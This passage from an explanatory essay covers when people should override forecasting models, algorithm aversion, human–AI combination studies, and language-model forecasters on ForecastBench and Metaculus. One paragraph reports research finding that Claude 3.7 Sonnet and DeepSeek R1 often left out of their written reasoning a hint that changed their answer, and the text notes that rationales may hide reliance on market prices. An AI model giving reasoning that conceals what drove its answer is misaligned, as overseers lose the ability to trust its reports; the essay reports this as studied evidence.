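| 1.5 times the model's | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Twice the model's | 1.12 | 1.32 |

A manager who is clearly less accurate than the model can still improve the forecast if the manager's errors differ enough from the model's. When the manager's errors are twice as large as the model's, an equal mix is worse than the model alone in both columns, so the manager's forecast should get much less than half the weight.

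A fixed mix of the model's and the expert's forecasts works badly in the broken-leg case. Averaging the table's 90% with an observer's 2% gives 46%, which is far too high for someone known to have a broken leg. Mixing is better for a manager who knows a little more than the model about most cases, while overriding is better for someone who occasionally learns one decisive fact. Mixing also removes the need to judge which cases are exceptional, which people are not very good at.

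### People who get advice from AI

Experiments with AI systems have tested that ability directly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so they could override it. Many tasks involved classification rather than forecasting, and not all the AI systems were explicit models, but the person faced the same choice of whether to accept the machine's answer.

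People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results worse by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

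| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A review is either fake or genuine, so people could change the AI's answer only by reversing it. For accuracy to fall from 73% to 69%, they must have reversed four more right answers than wrong ones in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, because a person can notice that an AI has mistaken a crow for a raven only by knowing the difference. If they are right, staff will often be poor at telling when to override a model, because organisations usually introduce one where it predicts better than their staff.

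The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. Each experiment measured the person and the AI with some random error, and whichever scored higher probably benefited a little from that error. This may account for a small part of the 0.23.

Showing people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference overall. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is because participants had no way to learn how reliable the AI was. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice or outcome feedback. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of the 74 papers.

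In studies with feedback, a person and an AI together beat the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations, while without feedback they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the estimates were a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Still, learning when a particular model fails may be easier than learning the weights of several cues from noisy outcomes, because the person has only one source to evaluate.

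### Why people override too often

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the fullest evidence on why people reject a better model. In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model used the same data. Before the paid forecasts, some participants saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results, some made their own predictions and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students.

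The model's forecasts correlated .53 with the results in this task, while people's correlated .16. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. The pattern held in three further experiments. In one of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Across all five studies, the model did better in 83% of the cases where a person saw both sets of forecasts. Even the people who saw it do better were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

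People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among participants who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 if they had seen no forecasts and 2.47 if they had seen their own results, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Self-regard can't fully explain this, because participants in another study responded in much the same way when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

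Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Participants earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth, and the model would have earned them an average of $1.78 out of $10. It missed that range more than four times in five, so anyone who had expected it to be nearly perfect had reason to trust it less. The mistake was to abandon it for forecasts that would have earned $1.38. In Brehmer's experiments on learning, people also abandoned the best available rule because it sometimes failed.

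People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people. In another experiment, which used the airline task, people chose whose forecast would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight per cent chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's forecast, and 66% when it was their own.

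These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not yet seen how well the algorithm did, and in Dietvorst's studies people with no such experience also tended to favour the model or were indifferent. Disappointment after visible errors and too much faith in one's own judgement therefore explain most overrides better than a general dislike of algorithms does. Planners and parole boards have both problems, since they see their model fail every month and the alternative is usually their own opinion.

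Expertise may make people too ready to discount a model's advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national-security professionals. Both groups made one estimate and three forecasts. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, and this made them less accurate. The study used only four questions, so it is limited evidence about experts in general.

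Fildes and Goodwin add that people can explain almost any movement on a chart after the fact. On the day news came of Saddam Hussein's capture in December 2003, the price of American government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News attributed both moves to the capture. Planners who can always find such an explanation will always have a reason to adjust the forecast. Making adjustments also feels like a skill, which can give planners the illusion of some control over random changes in demand.

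*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly, so allowing small changes may keep them from abandoning a model altogether. A tight limit on changes also limits the harm from bad ones. In the airline task, the model's average error was a little over four ranks and people's was over eight, so forecasts changed by at most one rank would still be much more accurate than people's own. But such a limit allows the small changes that did little for the sales forecasts and rules out the large ones that helped most. It would also stop an expert from making a large correction for a decisive fact the model leaves out, such as a broken leg.

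### Keeping a record of overrides

An organisation could instead allow large overrides but require a written reason for each one, and keep the model's original forecast for comparison. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

Software can make such a record automatically. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Trip.com in which a language model adjusts a statistical forecast instead of a planner. It can't alter the original forecast, and it has to log every change with supporting evidence. Once the actual sales are known, the system compares them with the original and adjusted forecasts and stores a note for next time.

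In one test, on ticket sales for a Chinese air route around the Spring Festival of 2026, a statistical model forecast that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level throughout the holiday. A language model overrode the forecast twice, based on the same holiday in earlier years, and reduced the average error during the holiday from 263% of actual sales to 33%. This was one holiday on one route, and a yearly festival is hardly a broken-leg case, since forecasters could have built its effect into the statistical model.

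A log lets a company apply Meehl's test to each kind of reason separately. Suppose a planner has made 200 overrides:

| Reason given | Overrides | Closer than the model |
|---|---|---|
| Large order already confirmed | 80 | 52 |
| Forecast looks too low | 120 | 55 |

The planner did better than the model in 65% of the overrides in the first group, which would be very unlikely if these overrides were no better than coin tosses. In the second group, the figure was only 46%. The company should stop the second kind of override and keep allowing the first, provided a check shows that the first kind's misses were not much larger than its gains. It could also add confirmed orders to the model.

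Some reasons for overriding a model come up too rarely to be checked against a track record. A planner may see only one factory fire in a career, and there will be no record of how well planners forecast after fires. The case for an override then has to depend on how directly the fact affects the outcome. A factory that has burned down can't ship its products, whatever its past sales, but a rumour that a competitor is in trouble leaves much more room for error.

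## Language-model forecasters: accurate without an explicit model

Developers have built systems that use language models to forecast elections, prices and wars from ordinary text. These systems can use information that a formula fitted to past sales can't, such as a news report that a factory has burned down. By late 2026, the best of them were about as accurate as the best human forecasters in the main public comparisons. Unlike explicit statistical models, most of these systems contain no list of cues and weights that anyone could read.

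### From a question to a probability

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works in four steps:

1. Several copies of a language model, called agents, research the question separately. Each agent runs a search, reads the results and uses them to choose its next search.
2. Each agent writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
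3. Another copy, the supervisor, compares the agents' reasoning, runs more searches on the points where they disagree, and gives a combined probability.
4. A formula moves this probability further from 50%.

Suppose four agents put the chance of a ceasefire at 20%, 25%, 30% and 65%, an average of 35%. If the supervisor searches further and finds that the fourth agent relied on a report of talks that have since collapsed, it may settle on 25%. When Alur and colleagues had a language model merge forecasts without further searches, the result was less accurate than a plain average because the model gave outliers too much weight.

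The formula in the last step, called Platt scaling, corrects language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. In its simplest form, it raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4), and 80% becomes 94%. The students in the calibration experiments needed the opposite correction, because they used extreme probabilities too often.

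Cassi AI's system first breaks the question into sub-questions, and it combines forecasts from several different language models. The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs much simpler bots, which search for news, answer a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submit a combination of the five answers. Under the prompt's instructions, the bots give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer to the question. The prompt also includes a statement that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

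Alur and colleagues call this "judgmental" forecasting, as distinct from statistical forecasting from tables of data. The label fits because an explicit model gives everyone who applies it the same answer, while these agents can find different articles and reach different probabilities on the same question. There is also no document that specifies how many points a failed round of talks should take off the chance of a ceasefire. The language model has billions of numerical weights, but, as in other large neural networks, none of them corresponds to a cue. Only the outer steps, such as averaging and Platt scaling, are explicit. This resembles Meehl's interview study, in which a crude formula combined the judges' ratings.

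### ForecastBench

The most cited comparison of language models with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It issues new questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are more varied, including one on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

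In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's leading system was 0.41, meaning that an equally accurate system would show a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The test found no clear difference in accuracy, but this does not show that there is none.

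Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as they stood in the autumn. On the benchmark's index, 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone would get by always answering 50%:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special preparation | Just over 61 |

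The superforecasters' score comes from the median forecast of about eight people per question, which makes it harder to match than a typical individual's. But they made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems later answered different questions. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

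Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that they normally do better when they discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its claim that forecasters do better in teams.

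AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May 2026. Answering those questions well involves looking up past values and working out base rates, which computers do quickly and people find tedious. Market questions often require judgement about one-off events, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on these too. The two types overlap, though. Good Judgment points out that one "market" question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends mostly on climate data.

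### How much the systems add to the market price

A more serious problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. A system that copied the price would look skilful without contributing anything. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated .994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted every displayed market price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying would have. ForecastBench also runs some language models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still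 less than they would have scored by copying it.

Dominus's main result is less favourable. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison used the market price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days after the price given in the prompt, so some of the 442 may have done worse only because the later price reflected newer information. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did significantly better than the market. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

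The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right", so the criticism doesn't show that people forecast these questions more independently than Cassi's system did. It does show that we need to subtract the copier's score before treating a high score on market questions as skill.

Alur and colleagues separated the contributions of price and search on 76 market questions from the original benchmark. Lower Brier scores are better:

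| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model with price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and price | 0.075 |

With good search, the system beat the market price even without seeing it. But it did worse than the market, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111, on a harder set of 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, each asked at five dates. These questions came from heavily traded markets, where the system probably had less to add to the price.

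These tests also used past events, so a search could turn up an article written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues used another language model to detect such leaks. Their hand check of 502 search records found that the model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. They estimate that fewer than 2% of search results contained a leak, but live contests avoid the problem altogether.

### People against bots on Metaculus

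Metaculus holds such contests, with up-to-date human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, have three days for each question and can discuss it. The bots get an hour and a half and can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. This design addresses several of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench, although every question resolves within months.

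On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Zero is a tie. The last column translates each average score into a single question on which the professionals gave the right answer 60%:

| Contest | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast by the bots |
|---|---|---|
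| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points. This implies a margin of error of about ±6 points, so either side could really have been somewhat ahead. The change since mid-2025 is much too large to be luck.

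Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Bots also seem to gain less from being combined into large teams, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, and adding weak forecasters to a good team lowered its score.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest, open to people and bots, with about fifty questions. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives the standings on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points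 to 621. De Neufville works with Preseen but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Winning one contest of fifty questions takes luck as well as skill, so the cup is weaker evidence than the professionals' shrinking lead over several seasons.

Performance on these questions may not carry over to others. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI itself. In Alexander's example, they gave only a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems,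 a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year.

### What an auditor can rerun

An auditor can easily test whether a language model's parole forecast depends on the prisoner's age by changing the age, running the system again and comparing the answers, provided the developer has saved the prompt, the model version and the search results. The auditor can't run the same test on a parole officer, who can't forget the case and judge it afresh.

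Because runs differ by chance, one comparison isn't enough. Suppose the forecasts from single runs have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With ten runs for each age, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3.6 points, so an effect of 3 points couldn't be distinguished from chance. With 200 runs for each age, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, but this requires 400 independent judgements of one prisoner, which no parole officer could supply.

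Rerunning can also test whole components. Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt with different language models or search tools. In all eight pairs that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, the bot that reasoned more scored higher. But such tests show effects one at a time. An auditor may find that being 23 adds 12 points for this prisoner, but it may add 3 for another, and there is no written weight to correct.

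Logs can also help developers find faults in a system. By reading them, Alur and colleagues discovered that their first supervisor was giving outliers too much weight. Metaculus' *FutureEval* mentions a developer who lost about $500 in prize money to a bug that nobody had caught. Some companies also publish their systems' rationales. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers search rationales from three AI forecasting companies alongside the forecasts. An outsider can check the facts in a rationale but usually can't rerun the system, since many of the leading systems are proprietary.

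A clear rationale may also leave out what determined the answer, as experts' explanations often do. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These were exam questions, and both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current forecasting systems.

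A market price in a forecasting prompt works much like such a hint. A rationale might discuss troop movements and negotiations at length even when the probability came mostly from the price. Some rationales do disclose the source. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market and wrote in its rationale for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." But a rationale that omits the price doesn't show whether the model used it. Removing the price and rerunning the forecast is a better test. Dominus compared ForecastBench's paired runs in this way and found that the models depended on the price for almost all their accuracy on market questions.

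### Learning from resolved questions

A language model's weights don't change while it is in use. A bot that has answered 300 questions has learned nothing from them unless someone retrains the model, adjusts its output or gives it a record of the results.

In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues tested retraining on two fairly small language models. Each model answered thousands of questions more than once, giving a written argument and a probability each time. The team paired each model's forecasts on the same question, marked which one in each pair was closer to the outcome, and trained the model to favour that kind of answer. On new questions, the trained models were 7% to 10% more accurate than before and matched the much larger GPT-4o.

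The team also trained versions of the models on randomly assigned outcomes. The models trained on real outcomes did better, so the improvement came at least partly from the outcomes and not just from practice in writing forecasts. The Good Judgment Project had no such comparison group.

Training on outcomes may have worked when experience did so little for people because it used many more cases. Training averages over thousands of outcomes, so a few misses by a good rule have little effect on what the model learns, while the typical member of the Good Judgment Project answered 65 questions.

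Recalibration is easier, because it changes only the language model's final probabilities. Most of the winning Metaculus bots recalibrate their forecasts and cap the most extreme ones. Bridgewater's full system had a Brier score of 0.108 on ForecastBench, while a version without the supervisor and Platt scaling scored 0.114, apparently on the same questions. If so, removing the two steps worsened the score by about 6%. That difference is small, but the superforecasters scored 0.111, so the system would have fallen behind them without the two steps.

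Bots improved rapidly on Metaculus as developers switched to stronger language models and improved the surrounding software, so their progress doesn't show that they learned from their own results. Metaculus estimates that the software helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Metaculus's own bots stayed the same throughout each season, while other developers could change theirs at any time, so the contests can't show whether a bot with notes on its past mistakes would forecast better than the same bot without them.

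### Combining language models with explicit ones

Someone who already has a forecast from a market or a statistical model may gain from a less accurate language model, just as a less accurate manager can improve a sales model's forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let g be the existing forecast and f the language model's. The combined forecast moves some fraction λ of the way from one to the other:

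combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

If a market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70%, the language model gives 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. To choose λ, one needs two averages from past questions. A is the average of (f − g)², the squared disagreement. M is the average of (f − g) × (g − outcome), which is negative if the language model tends to be lower than the market when the market is too high, and higher when it is too low. The combined Brier score is then

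Brier score of g + 2λM + λ²A

This is lowest when λ = −M/A, where the improvement is M²/A. If A is 0.04 and M is −0.008, the best λ is 0.2, which improves the Brier score by 0.0016. Using the language model alone (λ = 1) would worsen the score by 0.024.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four language models without access to search. The best model had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet a weighted combination improved on those forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The language models contributed most when a market had few traders or a crowd had few members. The existing forecast came from a statistical model for only 520 of the questions, so the result applies mainly to markets and crowds.

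When the language model saw the existing forecast before giving its own, its potential contribution fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An organisation that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore ask for it before showing the model the existing forecast. ForecastBench shows the existing forecast first on its market questions.

This hybrid also learns without retraining the language model. As questions resolve, the method re-estimates how much weight to give each source, using only outcomes known at the time. For a new source with few results, it relies mostly on the weights that have worked across all sources. Anyone can read these weights, but they don't show how the language model arrived at its 55%.

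A language model can also adjust a statistical forecast, as Trip.com's does, or write the statistical model itself. In 2025, researchers at Google described a language-model system that writes forecasting programs, tests them and revises the best ones. They reported that it had produced 14 models that predicted American COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official ensemble. The test used past data, and live forecasting would be a harder test. Because each model is an ordinary program, a critic can run it, change its assumptions and look for bugs, as titotal did with the AI 2027 model, without knowing how the language model came up with it.
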